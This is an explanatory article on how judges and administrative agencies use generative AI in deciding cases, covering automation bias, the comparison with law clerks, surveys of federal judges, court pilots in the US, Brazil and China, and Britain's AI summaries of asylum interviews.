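# Generative AI in the decisions of courts and administrative agencies: how people should work with it

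## What changes when a judge or official decides with generative AI?

Adjudication means deciding an individual case by applying law to facts. Judges do this in courts, and tribunal members and officials do it for administrative agencies, the public bodies that grant or refuse benefits, permits, visas and licences. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, some of them have begun to use generative AI, software that produces new text from a request. This is usually a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text.

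Courts and agencies have long used computers to store files, search case law and fill in standard letters. The lawyer Jeffrey Ehrlich observes in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* (2026) that LLMs can now also read both sides' papers in a motion or an appeal, analyse the legal issues and draft the ruling. The decision-maker (the judge, tribunal member or official who has legal authority to decide and who signs the decision) used to form a view of the case by doing these tasks.

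### The steps of a decision

Suppose a warehouse worker with a back injury claims a disability benefit. An official refuses the claim, and the worker appeals to a judge. The official and the judge go through much the same steps, and an LLM can be used in nearly all of them.

Someone has to read the file, which may run to hundreds of pages of forms, letters and medical records. An LLM can summarise it, build a timeline or find the page where a doctor mentions lifting. This saves hours, but a reader who starts from the summary has little reason to look for what it left out.

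The decision-maker then has to find the facts, such as whether the worker could lift ten kilograms in March when one doctor says yes and another says no. An LLM can set the two reports side by side and point to contradictions, but it has no special way of knowing which doctor is right. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) argues that giving a model more legal text does not help, because the question is about everyday events and often depends on whether a witness is credible. If a fact remains uncertain, a legal rule called the burden of proof determines who loses, and software that simply picked the more likely story would skip that rule.

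To find the applicable law, the official has to search for the right words and also identify the version of the statute in force when the worker fell ill, any transitional provisions, and any special rule that displaces a general one. An LLM can suggest provisions and explain how they fit together, but someone must then check that they fit together as it describes.

The judge or official then decides the outcome. For example, if a statute requires "substantial work", they must decide whether three hours a day at a desk is substantial. An LLM can recommend an answer or make the best case for each side. Judges have a duty to give judgment even when the matter is unclear or the law has a gap.

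Writing out the reasons for a decision also tests it. Judges sometimes find that an opinion "will not write," meaning that they cannot make a sound written argument for the result they had in mind. Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, expects AI to produce persuasive prose for almost any conclusion in a contested case. If he is right, a judge who delegates the writing to AI is less likely to discover that the argument fails.

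Last, the decision-maker signs, and the text takes legal effect.

Law schools teach a shorter version of this sequence as IRAC, for issue, rule, application and conclusion. Linna and Linna organise their analysis around it and note that it has no letter for the facts. Re instead separates the rule an appeal court lays down, the result it reaches and the opinion that justifies them. For each, he distinguishes a judge who works independently, one who takes guidance from AI and one who delegates the job to it. A judge might choose the result independently, take guidance on the rule and delegate the opinion. Re acknowledges that using AI for one part can affect another, since a judge who wanted help only with the wording may change her mind about the outcome while revising the AI's draft.

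### How the text comes about

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, has it assign a probability to every possible next token, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that came next in the text more probable. After a vast number of adjustments, the model reproduces grammar, legal style and much of the content of its training texts. Developers then train it further, for instance on human ratings of its answers.

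The program writes one token at a time. Suppose that after the words "The claim is" the model gives "refused" a probability of 0.6 and "allowed" 0.3. The program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature increases or reduces the differences between the probabilities. Halving it squares the ratio between them, so two to one becomes four to one. The random draw is one reason the same request can produce different answers. It also affects what comes next, because once "refused" is in the text, the most likely continuation is a set of reasons for refusing. Many newer models generate working before they answer, which improves results on many problems, but they produce this working one token at a time too.

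No step in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. A model can therefore produce a hallucination, which is output that presents something false or nonexistent as fact, such as an invented case.

Retrieval-augmented generation reduces the problem by first searching for documents, such as statutes, judgments or pages of the case file, and then having the model write its answer from them. In *The tool followed my instructions*, Scott Schlegel, an appellate judge in Louisiana, describes such a tool and contrasts it with a general chatbot that imitates a lawyer's language from memory. He had the retrieval tool verify the parties' authorities, research the law, summarise the record and build a timeline before it drafted a neutral memo, and he told it not to recommend a result. Retrieval lets a reviewer (the decision-maker, clerk or other staff member who checks the output before it is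 used) open the source and compare it with the output. The search may still miss the decisive document, and the model may still misdescribe a real one.

Readers have usually taken well-made legal prose as a sign of work, since someone who could write ten clear pages on the meaning of a statute had probably read it. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that LLMs make this inference unreliable, because they produce plausible opinions without the legal reasoning that gives an opinion its authority. They say anyone who uses an LLM to interpret law should show that its answer stays the same when the wording of the request, the settings or the model changes, and that the answer measures what it is meant to measure, such as how ordinary speakers understand a word. When they reworked experiments by judges and scholars who favour the method, small changes often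 flipped results in ways that would have altered the outcome of a case.

*Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama et al., 2025) found the same weakness on English-language questions of interpretation. Changing the format of a question could lead a model to a wildly different conclusion, and the models' agreement with human judgments was weak to moderate. Newer models may well be steadier, but that would answer only the first of the two questions, and a better model writes no less smoothly when it is wrong.

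### A score and a draft

Machine advice reached the courts before LLMs did. For years, American judges have received risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on these instruments, including COMPAS, a commercial product, and the Public Safety Assessment, which computes its scores from nine factors. A predictive model outputs a probability, say 65 per cent, which its designers convert into a category such as "high risk". Choosing the threshold is a value judgment, because a lower one labels more harmless people dangerous and a higher one misses more people who will offend. The judge still makes the decision and can weigh things the instrument does not record, such as remorse. Judges often override the scores, and the review finds that the scores have at most modest effects on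 pretrial and sentencing decisions.

That finding is a poor guide to how AI-written drafts will affect decisions. A judge who sees "high risk" still has to decide what follows from it and build an argument in which the score is one item. A draft already contains the whole argument, including the choice of which facts to mention, and the judge can adopt all of it by signing. This is an inference from the form of the advice, and it needs testing on people who review drafts.

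Mistakes are also harder to count when AI drafts an opinion than when it makes a prediction. Researchers can compare a prediction that a released defendant will miss a court date with what happens, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that there is no such benchmark for the legal correctness of an opinion. In one respect a draft is better suited to review, provided someone actually reviews it. Its reasons are written out, and a person who knows the law and the file can test each of them without understanding the model.

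### The comparison with a law clerk

Judges who favour the technology usually liken it to a law clerk, often a recent graduate, who researches and drafts for a judge. In *You Already Know How to Do This*, Schlegel tells his colleagues that anyone who has worked with a clerk already knows how to work with AI. A Daily Journal column, *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it*, makes a similar comparison in reply to a retired appellate justice who had called for alarm. It argues that clerks and staff attorneys draft memos and tentative rulings every day, and that nobody calls it an abdication when judges revise and sign them.

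This is an accurate description of how courts work. Re reports that clerks ghostwrite the vast majority of American judicial opinions, and he compares chambers to a painter's studio where the master signs the apprentices' work. He calls the result "ratified rationalizations", justifications that somebody else writes and the judge endorses. The comparison also holds for responsibility. Lord Justice Birss of the Court of Appeal in England, quoted in Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says*, calls it "obviously ridiculous" for a judge to blame AI for citing a case that does not exist.

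A judge can infer less from an LLM's draft than from a clerk's. When a clerk writes twelve pages on the worker's back injury, the judge knows that a person has been through the medical records, because the clerk could hardly have written the pages otherwise. The judge has also hired the clerk, has seen their earlier work, and knows roughly where it tends to go wrong. A clerk who is having difficulty usually shows it, by writing a thin passage or asking for help, whereas an LLM's prose is about equally assured throughout. If the judge asks why the draft prefers one doctor to the other, a clerk can recall what decided the matter, but an LLM generates a new answer that may have nothing to do with how it produced the draft.

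The Daily Journal column is therefore right that delegation is not new, but wrong that every objection applies equally to clerks. Judges learned how closely to check a draft by working with people, and an LLM's drafts lack several of the cues they relied on.

The arrival of clerks also changed judging. Re notes that Supreme Court opinions have tended to become longer, more alike and more filled with citations since clerks and laptops came into use. An LLM costs far less than a clerk, and he expects courts to attach instant explanations to rulings that now have none, such as one-line refusals of an appeal. Those explanations might be unrelated to the court's actual reasons. An LLM's misunderstanding could also spread further than a clerk's, which stays in one set of chambers, because thousands of decision-makers may use the same model.

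### Courts and agencies

The clerk comparison comes from courts and fits agencies less well. Many officials who decide benefit claims or permit applications have no clerk and work through a queue of cases using a case-management system and a stock of standard paragraphs. An agency may decide more claims in a week than a court hears in a year, so a few minutes saved on each file add up, as does a small error repeated in every letter.

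Judges are also more independent than agency officials. Nobody may tell a judge how to decide the worker's appeal. The official who refused the claim answers to managers, follows internal guidance and often has targets to meet, and the agency can require the official to use an AI tool. Tribunal members and administrative law judges are somewhere in between, because they decide cases independently but may depend on an agency or ministry for staff and software.

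In common-law courts the parties assemble the evidence, and each side has a motive to attack the other's, but an agency commonly puts the file together itself. German law, for example, requires authorities to investigate the facts on their own initiative and to consider everything relevant to the case, including what favours the applicant. If the agency's summary omits a hospital letter, there is no opponent to produce it, and the caseworker may not know it is missing.

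Appeals correct some of this, though how much varies by country. In Britain, a tribunal can decide a refused benefit claim afresh. In the United States, a federal court reviewing a refused disability claim mainly checks whether substantial evidence supports the agency's findings and whether the agency applied the law correctly. Many people never appeal, so the official's reading of their file is the only one it gets.

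Written reasons also carry different weight in courts and agencies. Re points out that a court's opinion is often part of its order, as when the court sends a case back for proceedings "consistent with this opinion", and that later courts take their rule from it. An agency's decision can also be overturned if its explanation is bad, but the order to pay or refuse is separate from the explanation. Re predicts that frontline adjudicators with many cases will drift towards delegating the opinion to AI, while the highest courts will take guidance from it.

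### People and automation

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study and design of how people use computer systems and how the systems shape what people do. HCI researchers, and researchers in related fields who study pilots and plant operators, encountered the problem of people supervising automated systems inattentively long before judges did. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse", which leads people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. They used "disuse" for the neglect of automation that would have helped.

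Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to stop looking, when one's own check would have shown it wrong. For example, an official reads in a summary that a worker had no treatment after May, and does not open the July hospital letter that would have shown otherwise. Anchoring is the influence of a first number, answer or draft on later judgment, even when it is arbitrary. For example, an official who would have assessed a disability at 40 per cent on her own reads a draft with a figure of 20, checks it, and corrects it only to 25.

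Designers aim for appropriate reliance, which means that users accept output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. An official who rejects all output fails this standard, and so does one who accepts all of it. An interface is AI-resilient if it helps users notice and recover from wrong or unsuitable output.

The more common promise in rules and product brochures is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before the output takes effect. The phrase doesn't specify what the person must do. It covers both clicking "approve" and the much stricter workflow that Schlegel proposes in *The Order of Work*. In that workflow, software checks the citations and then stops, and the generative tools stay locked until a clerk or staff lawyer certifies that they have considered the pleadings and completed a first analysis. HCI researchers call this kind of design cognitive forcing because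 it makes the user think before seeing the machine's answer.

To say where in the work a machine enters, the field has a standard scheme. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a task into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. They start from the observation that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Applied to the worker's claim, the scheme looks like this:

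| Stage | Legal task | What an LLM can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collecting the file, finding statutes and precedents | Search results, extracts, transcripts |
| Analysing it | Summarising evidence, identifying issues, comparing arguments | Summary, timeline, list of contradictions |
| Choosing | Settling disputed facts, applying the rule, reaching the outcome | Recommended result |
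| Acting | Signing, notifying the worker, paying or refusing | Decision letter ready to send |

The table has no separate row for writing reasons, because a draft decision contains selected facts, an analysis of them and a choice. Someone who asks an LLM for "a draft" automates much of the first three stages with one request, but may think of it only as help with typing.

The degree of automation matters as much as the stage. Parasuraman and colleagues use a ten-level scale, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides and acts on its own, ignoring the person. At level two the computer offers a full set of options, at level three it narrows them to a few, at level four it suggests one, and at level five it carries that one out if the person approves. A single finished draft that awaits a signature belongs at levels four and five. Two drafts, one allowing the worker's claim and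 one refusing it, would be lower on the scale, even though the same model wrote both.

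## How do courts use generative AI in deciding cases?

Most judges who use generative AI seem to use it for tasks well below a finished draft on that scale. The best evidence comes from the United States, where Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of federal judges for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026). Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) says the researchers knew of no earlier survey of this kind.

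### What American federal judges report

The researchers listed 1,738 active judges in the federal bankruptcy, district and appeals courts, including the magistrate judges who assist the district courts. They randomly selected about 29 per cent of each type of judge, 502 in all. In December 2025 they emailed these judges a five-minute questionnaire, and 112 answered.

Just over 60 per cent of the respondents had used at least one of twelve named AI tools in their judicial work. About 22 per cent used a tool daily or weekly, and the other users did so monthly or rarely. Judges favoured AI tools built into legal databases they already knew. Thirty-eight per cent had tried the AI research features of Westlaw, a large commercial database, compared with 29 per cent who had tried ChatGPT.

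Another question asked what they used AI for, and they could tick several tasks.

| Task | Share of judges | Number (of 110) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% | 33 |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% | 17 |
| Drafting letters, emails, articles | 7.3% | 8 |
| Editing letters, emails, articles | 4.5% | 5 |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% | 5 |
| Editing orders, opinions and other case documents | 2.7% | 3 |
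| Drafting orders, opinions and other case documents | 1.8% | 2 |
| Making decisions | 1.8% | 2 |
| No use of AI at work | 50.9% | 56 |

The questionnaire did not define "make decisions", so it is hard to know what the two judges who ticked it do with AI. The last row is also hard to reconcile with the 38 per cent who had never used any of the named tools. Fifteen judges said they don't use AI at work after reporting that they used one of the tools, in three cases weekly. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges made an oversight or used the tools so rarely that they forgot. Some may not think of a search box in Westlaw as AI.

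Forty per cent of the judges surveyed said that others in their chambers, the office a judge shares with clerks and assistants, use AI for legal research. Some admitted that they did not know what their clerks did. The true figure is probably higher, since a judge is more likely to miss a clerk's use of AI than to imagine it. One respondent described a clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for a memo on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases in the AI version were fake.

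Judges' rules on AI in their chambers are more alike than their official policies suggest. A third permit AI, 20 per cent formally prohibit it, 18 per cent discourage it and 24 per cent have no official policy. Yet one judge who prohibits AI lets clerks use Westlaw's version for research, and one who permits and encourages it forbids clerks to use it to generate any of the content of an order or opinion. Many of the judges who added comments described much the same rule, whichever policy they had selected. They allowed staff to search with AI, but required somebody to verify the results and people to do the writing. A few were stricter, while one was happy for staff to consult AI, a book or a cousin, provided the result was correct.

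The 112 judges who answered may not represent all 1,738, because judges chose whether to reply. If the 112 were a random sample of all the judges, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share who have used AI would be roughly 53 to 70 per cent. But of the 502 judges asked, 69 reported using a tool, 43 reported never using one, and 390 did not answer. The share of the 502 who have used AI would be 14 per cent if none of those 390 had used it, and 91 per cent if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but drawing the names at random doesn't narrow that range, because it only determines who is asked. Enthusiasts may have been more willing to reply, or judges who wanted to hide their use of AI may have been less willing.

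The survey's ranking of tasks is more reliable than its estimates of how common each one is. Drafting could be as common as research only if judges who draft with AI failed to reply, or concealed that use, far more often than judges who only search with it. That could have happened to some extent, since drafting attracts the most criticism, but the gap between the two uses is very large. Comparisons between types of judge are much less reliable. Daily or weekly use was 32 per cent among bankruptcy judges and 14 per cent among district judges, but these percentages are based on 31 and 43 people, and only six appeals judges replied.

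The survey closed on 19 December 2025, and practice has probably changed since. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) described federal judges trying generative AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings. Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, told a conference in March that he had recently used it during a hearing to research a question that had just come up.

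### A voting-law trial in Texas

*Judging AI* (Rodriguez 2025) describes the work in much more detail than survey categories such as "reviewing documents" do. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal district judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, presided over a challenge by advocacy groups, voters and an election official to some two dozen provisions of a Texas election law. The case involved about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of trial transcript. There was no jury, so Rodriguez had to find the facts himself and set them out in writing.

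He first had trouble finding anything. The court's filing system searches by keyword and cannot search the many documents that exist only as images. Merlin, a company that makes document-search software for litigation, offered to help. After the court's IT department vetted it for security, chambers uploaded the testimony, the exhibits, the parties' briefs and proposed findings, and the judge's earlier orders. The software converted the images into text and found key passages without elaborate queries. This seems to have given him less trouble than anything else he tried.

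Rodriguez then compared an intern's summary with Merlin's. He asked the intern to describe how voters in Texas vote from their cars at the kerb, using one witness's testimony from one day of the trial. He put the general question to Merlin, which uses retrieval-augmented generation, and within seconds it drew an answer from several witnesses' testimony in court and in depositions (sworn testimony taken before trial). The intern's summary was more focused, and Rodriguez thought it would have been more useful for pasting into an opinion. Merlin's was broader, and he used it as a way into the evidence, clicking through to the transcript wherever the summary seemed thin. He acknowledges that the comparison was uneven because the two had different assignments, and he doesn't report how many errors either summary contained.

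Rodriguez tested drafting only after he had published his own ruling on the issue, which he kept out of the uploaded material. The issue was a restriction on paid canvassers who talk to voters in the presence of a mail-in ballot. He first asked for a full opinion on whether the restriction violated the right to free speech. Merlin used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM from 2024, to write 1,685 summaries covering all the uploaded material and then compose an answer from them. The draft was twelve pages long, of which two or three were relevant. The rest discussed other parts of the law, and parties who had never challenged the restriction or had already left the case. On standing, which is whether a plaintiff is affected enough to sue, the draft listed ways organisations in general can qualify but did not work out which of these plaintiffs did.

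The draft agreed with him on one point. The parties had disputed how demanding a test to apply to the restriction, and the model, like the judge, chose "strict scrutiny", the test the plaintiffs wanted. Rodriguez suspects that the model chose it because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. A reviewer who checked only whether the draft named the right test would have approved it.

In his second attempt, Rodriguez stopped asking for legal conclusions, because Merlin had no legal database, and asked only for findings of fact. He named the plaintiffs and defendants, defined terms, set out five headings and asked for citations to testimony. The ten-page response impressed him. It described one organisation that had cancelled candidate forums, another that had stopped its caravans to the polls, and a state official who could not say how close a canvasser had to be for a conversation to count as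 "in person". Rodriguez calls the examples of curtailed outreach specific and accurate, though some concerned organisations other than the five he had named in his prompt.

A good part of the improvement came from the judge. Rodriguez writes that he had to build some judgments about the facts and claims into the prompt. For example, he asked for factual conclusions "showing how Section 7.04 has limited the plaintiff organizations' free speech", although the trial was partly about whether the section had limited it. He did not ask for testimony that canvassing had gone on much as before. This does no harm when the judge has already ruled, but an undecided judge would have received ten well-sourced pages supporting one side.

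Rodriguez also used Clearbrief, a program that works inside Microsoft Word and scores how well a cited source supports the sentence that relies on it. His chambers use it to check the parties' briefs, and to check his draft opinions before he publishes them. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a person reviews a machine's draft.

In the 2025 article, Rodriguez said that he did not use generative AI to draft orders he would file, and that he would not currently do so. By April 2026 he sometimes did. Wu reports in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* that in areas of law he knows well, Rodriguez will decide a case and then have a tool draft the ruling. He also uploads the filings before a hearing and immediately gets a chronology that would have taken a clerk half an hour or more. In an age discrimination case, he said, he might upload all the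 evidence and ask for any statement that appears discriminatory. That request is narrower than the one that failed in the voting case, and he can check each statement the tool finds against the page it came from.

### Learned Hand in Los Angeles and Michigan

Unlike Rodriguez, who chose his own tools, some judges in Los Angeles have one that their court chose. About half a dozen civil judges there have access to Learned Hand, software from a company that former law clerk Shlomo Klapper founded in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*. The pilot began early in 2026, runs into early 2027 and costs a little over $300,000. It mostly covers civil motions, such as requests for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) and for approval of class-action settlements.

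The software condenses hundreds of pages of motion papers. It can also draft a tentative ruling in the judge's style, using samples of the judge's earlier writing. Tentative rulings are a Californian custom in which the judge tells the parties the likely outcome before the hearing, and they argue about it. The losing side can therefore challenge an error before the ruling becomes final, at least if it has the means to find the error. Klapper says that a function called "Deep Verify" checks every sentence of a draft order against the citations and links to the sources. The Los Angeles Times gives no error rate for it.

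The court requires judges "to review and edit the draft" before they adopt it, and officials promise an independent review before publication. As quoted, the rule doesn't specify how much a judge has to read or change, and it applies only once a draft exists. The Los Angeles district attorney, Nathan Hochman, sees a use for AI in repetitive motions that cite the same cases. But he worries about judges being given a proposed outcome before they have taken a position, which he said greatly influences them. A Los Angeles judge outside the pilot, who spoke anonymously, also feared that a draft could anchor a judge's thinking even if the judge rejects it.

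The court's spokesman, Rob Oftring, replied with the familiar comparison to research attorneys and clerks, whose help, he said, does not replace the judge's independent role. That doesn't really answer Hochman, who had said that a clerk's tentative ruling also sways a judge. If Hochman is right, the help Oftring cites is an example of the problem. The court could answer the objection more directly by having judges record a provisional view before they open the draft.

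Three judges say they already use AI to start a written ruling only after they have decided the case: Samantha Jessner, who is testing Learned Hand in Los Angeles; Rodriguez; and Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida. Jessner told Wu that she also asks Learned Hand for the controlling California authorities on a subject. Patterson's court is trying its tools on both old and active cases. He called the preliminary results very positive, but Wu's report contains no measurements of them. With old cases, a court could measure performance by comparing the machine's draft with a ruling that a judge wrote without it.

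The Michigan Supreme Court has used Learned Hand since the summer of 2025 to review applications for permission to appeal in civil and criminal cases. This use is less visible than a tentative ruling because a state supreme court turns down most such applications, often in a line or two. If an AI summary leaves out the one argument that deserved a hearing, the applicant may never learn of the omission and has no higher state court to ask.

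Klapper's company says courts in ten states use the product. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports that Riverside County is also testing it, and that internal documents point to possible use in criminal cases. The Los Angeles contract mentions one such use, for applications for relief after a conviction. The criminal courts there had not started using the tool when the Los Angeles Times reported on it.

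### Brazil, China and elsewhere

American courts mostly buy AI from vendors, and often each court or judge decides separately whether to use it. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes Brazilian courts that instead build their own generative systems under national rules. Isabela Ferrari is a Brazilian federal judge who helped draft those rules.

Brazil had about 83.8 million active proceedings in 2023. Only about 12 per cent of cases settle, and the average judge closes more than 2,000 a year, or 8.6 final rulings per working day. An eight-hour day leaves about 56 minutes for each final ruling, including reading, and judges must also make many interim rulings in those eight hours.

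Brazil's courts also had digital records they could use to build AI tools. By 2021, parties filed 97 per cent of new cases electronically. The National Council of Justice, which supervises every court except the Supreme Court, has since gathered more than 337 million proceedings in a single data store called CODEX. Individual courts develop their own tools, such as Assis, a generative assistant that the Rio de Janeiro state court designed for particular judicial tasks.

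Brazil's National Council of Justice issued its first AI rules in 2020. Ferrari and colleagues report that these rules barred AI from criminal sentencing and risk assessment and elsewhere allowed it only to assist judges, not to decide. When judges began using generative tools, the council replaced those rules with Resolution 615 of 2025, which sorts uses by risk. It bans some uses, such as predicting from personality traits whether someone will reoffend, and requires safeguards for others that it classes as high-risk. Human oversight is a central principle of the Brazilian approach, but judges issue 8.6 rulings a day, so the time they have for oversight may matter as much as the principle.

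Chinese courts use software for more of the judging. A national system called Same Type Case Reference finds earlier cases that resemble the present one, analyses them and drafts a judgment. The government wants courts to work quickly and on a large scale, and to decide similar cases the same way. Basing drafts on similar cases helps with consistency, but it may favour the usual outcome when the facts are unusual. Some local courts also offer "robojudges" and self-service mediation. A national foundation model, a large general model on which courts can build applications, is meant to serve judges, lawyers and the public.

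Ferrari and colleagues rely on public documents and secondary literature for China, so they explain what the systems are for better than how often judges accept the drafts. Not every machine-drafted judgment comes from an LLM. Some courts around the world earlier tried software that assembled decisions from patterns in past rulings, and many have dropped it as generative models improved.

In several other countries, the strongest evidence comes from judges' own decisions. In January 2023, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, included ChatGPT's answers in a ruling on health cover for an autistic child. The Constitutional Court found in judgment T-323 of 2024 that this did not breach due process, because the judge had reasoned to his decision before consulting the chatbot. In March 2023, Judge Anoop Chitkara of the Punjab and Haryana High Court in India quoted ChatGPT on the law of bail in an order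 refusing bail, but added that he was not relying on the answer for the merits. In England in 2025, the tax tribunal judge Christopher McNall disclosed in *VP Evans v HMRC* that he had used AI to summarise the documents in a case he decided without a hearing. These are individual uses that the judges chose to disclose, so they don't show how common the practice is.

### Caseloads and machine-written complaints

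Courts everywhere give much the same reason for adopting these tools, which is that they have too many cases and too few people. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that panellists at a Stanford conference in April 2026 said American state judges have more than 100 cases on some mornings and three-quarters of litigants have no lawyer. Klapper recalls cases that sat on his desk for nearly a year because he never had five free hours to read the motions. He also predicts a "tsunami" of filings from people who use ChatGPT in place of a lawyer. He has a commercial interest in this prediction because he sells a product meant to ease the caseload, but researchers have found some evidence for it.

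*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share involving people who represented themselves was about 11 per cent for years, then reached 16.8 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* puts that year's number at 41,490 filings, nearly double the average before generative AI. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar rise, from 11.33 to 16.94 per cent, in about 2.8 million filings. Both studies cover federal civil cases over largely the same years, so their agreement mainly confirms that the cases were counted correctly.

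Neither count by itself shows that AI caused the rise. The best clue is that Shah and Levy found the rise concentrated in types of case that call for formulaic documents, which a chatbot can produce easily, and absent from more complex types. A general increase in disputes or legal fees would not obviously produce that pattern.

Detecting AI-written text in the filings is harder. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises Shah and Levy for relying on Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. The accuracy test they cite did not include legal writing, and research has found that detectors wrongly flag non-native English speakers more often than others. Many people without lawyers may well be non-native speakers. The criticism applies to the estimates of AI-written text, not to the count of self-represented cases, which comes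 from court records.

In November 2026 Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reported on a study of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, from four county courts. In Santa Clara County, more than a third of the 2026 complaints that the researchers examined showed signs that AI had helped to write them, compared with almost none of those from 2022. The study also showed how easily such an estimate can be wrong. Depending on its settings, one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 per cent of the same 2026 complaints. Detectors look for habits of style, such as stock phrases and a narrow vocabulary, that were common in lawyers' writing long before LLMs.

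To calibrate the detectors, the researchers needed court filings that AI had certainly helped to write. They took them from legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of cases in which judges had reprimanded parties for citing fictitious authorities, and combined them with controls to form a benchmark. Their method estimates what share of a batch of complaints resembles the filings with invented cases more than filings from before ChatGPT.

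Stanford HAI calls the resulting estimates conservative. That seems right in one respect, because people who submit invented cases are careless users, and the method may not detect a chatbot's draft that a lawyer has rewritten. But the estimates could also be too high if lawyers' own style has changed since 2022, perhaps because they now read so much machine prose. The figure also covers any sort of assistance, from polishing a paragraph to drafting a whole complaint. And a third of complaints is a share, which doesn't measure any increase in their number, since some of those plaintiffs would have sued anyway and paid somebody to write the same document.

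## How do administrative agencies use generative AI in their decisions?

In an agency, management usually decides whether to use generative AI, and everyone who does the same job gets the same tool, whereas most American judges can decide for themselves whether to try it. Agencies use generative AI to prepare files for officials, draft decisions in individual cases, and draft the general rules that officials later apply. The best evidence on preparing files comes from Britain's asylum system. Nevada has published much less about its AI-drafted rulings on unemployment benefits. An American plan to draft transport regulations with AI has so far produced promises but no measurements.

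### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decides who gets asylum. An official interviews the claimant, consults the ministry's notes on conditions in the claimant's country, and writes a decision. The interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more.

Two LLM tools help with this work. Asylum Case Summarisation turns the transcript into a short summary. Asylum Policy Search answers typed questions from the country notes, and officials must also open the full note. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, both run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The group campaigns for digital rights and wants the ministry to suspend both tools, but much of its evidence comes from the ministry's own answers to members of parliament and freedom of information requests.

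The Home Office tested the tools in 2024 and reported these results in its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
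| Survey responses used | 26 | 39 |
| Respondents who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

Officials with the tool spent an average of about 49 minutes reviewing a transcript, compared with about 72 minutes for those without it, which is 23 minutes (32 per cent) less. These figures are rough because officials logged their own times and the ministry picked offices that were available rather than typical.

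The Home Office also concluded that the summaries neither improved nor harmed the quality of decisions. But technical specialists had read every summary before officials could use it, and had removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore tested summaries that an expert had already approved, whereas officials now receive them without that approval. Even so, 23 per cent of survey respondents (six people) were not fully confident in the summaries.

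The measure of quality was weak too. The ministry graded a sample of decisions with its usual system and found that similar proportions passed with and without the tool, but it published neither the proportions nor the size of the sample. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, gives reasons to doubt the grading itself. His inspectors calculated that 54 per cent of decisions in the year to October 2025 had earned one of the top two grades, and could not reconcile this with the ministry's figure of 62 per cent. Senior caseworkers who checked the graders' assessments found only 38 per cent of them satisfactory. Grading this unreliable could easily miss a modest effect of the summaries.

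All asylum officials have had the policy search tool since July 2025 and the interview summaries since late April 2026. Specialists checked 203 summaries in the first months of full use. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports from freedom of information replies that 139 passed and 45 (22 per cent) failed. Specialists then rechecked 56 that had failed or raised questions, and failed 30 of them, about 15 per cent of the 203. If the specialists chose the summaries at random, the true rate of confirmed failures was probably between 11 and 20 per cent.

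That is worse than the 9 per cent in the pilot, although the two tests used different criteria. In the pilot, missing information was enough to get a summary removed. The specialists now score five criteria, but a summary fails only if they find it unhelpful for getting to know the case or score it low for factual consistency. They also score relevance, which covers whether the most important facts are missing, but a summary cannot fail for low relevance alone. The newer figure may therefore undercount omissions.

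The Open Rights Group estimates that specialists checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries. It divides the 203 they checked by about 70,000 cases, which is four months at the ministry's average of 17,515 cases a month. The ministry has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, and 70,000 looks high, because only about 58,500 cases were waiting for a first decision in October 2025. Even if the tool wrote a quarter as many, specialists checked about one in 86.

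Officials can report bad summaries by email, and they sent seven reports in four months. At a failure rate of 15 per cent, even 10,000 summaries would include 1,500 faulty ones, so officials either missed nearly all the faults or did not report them. The policy search tool now gets even less attention. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that a minister confirmed in August 2026 that the ministry had stopped testing it.

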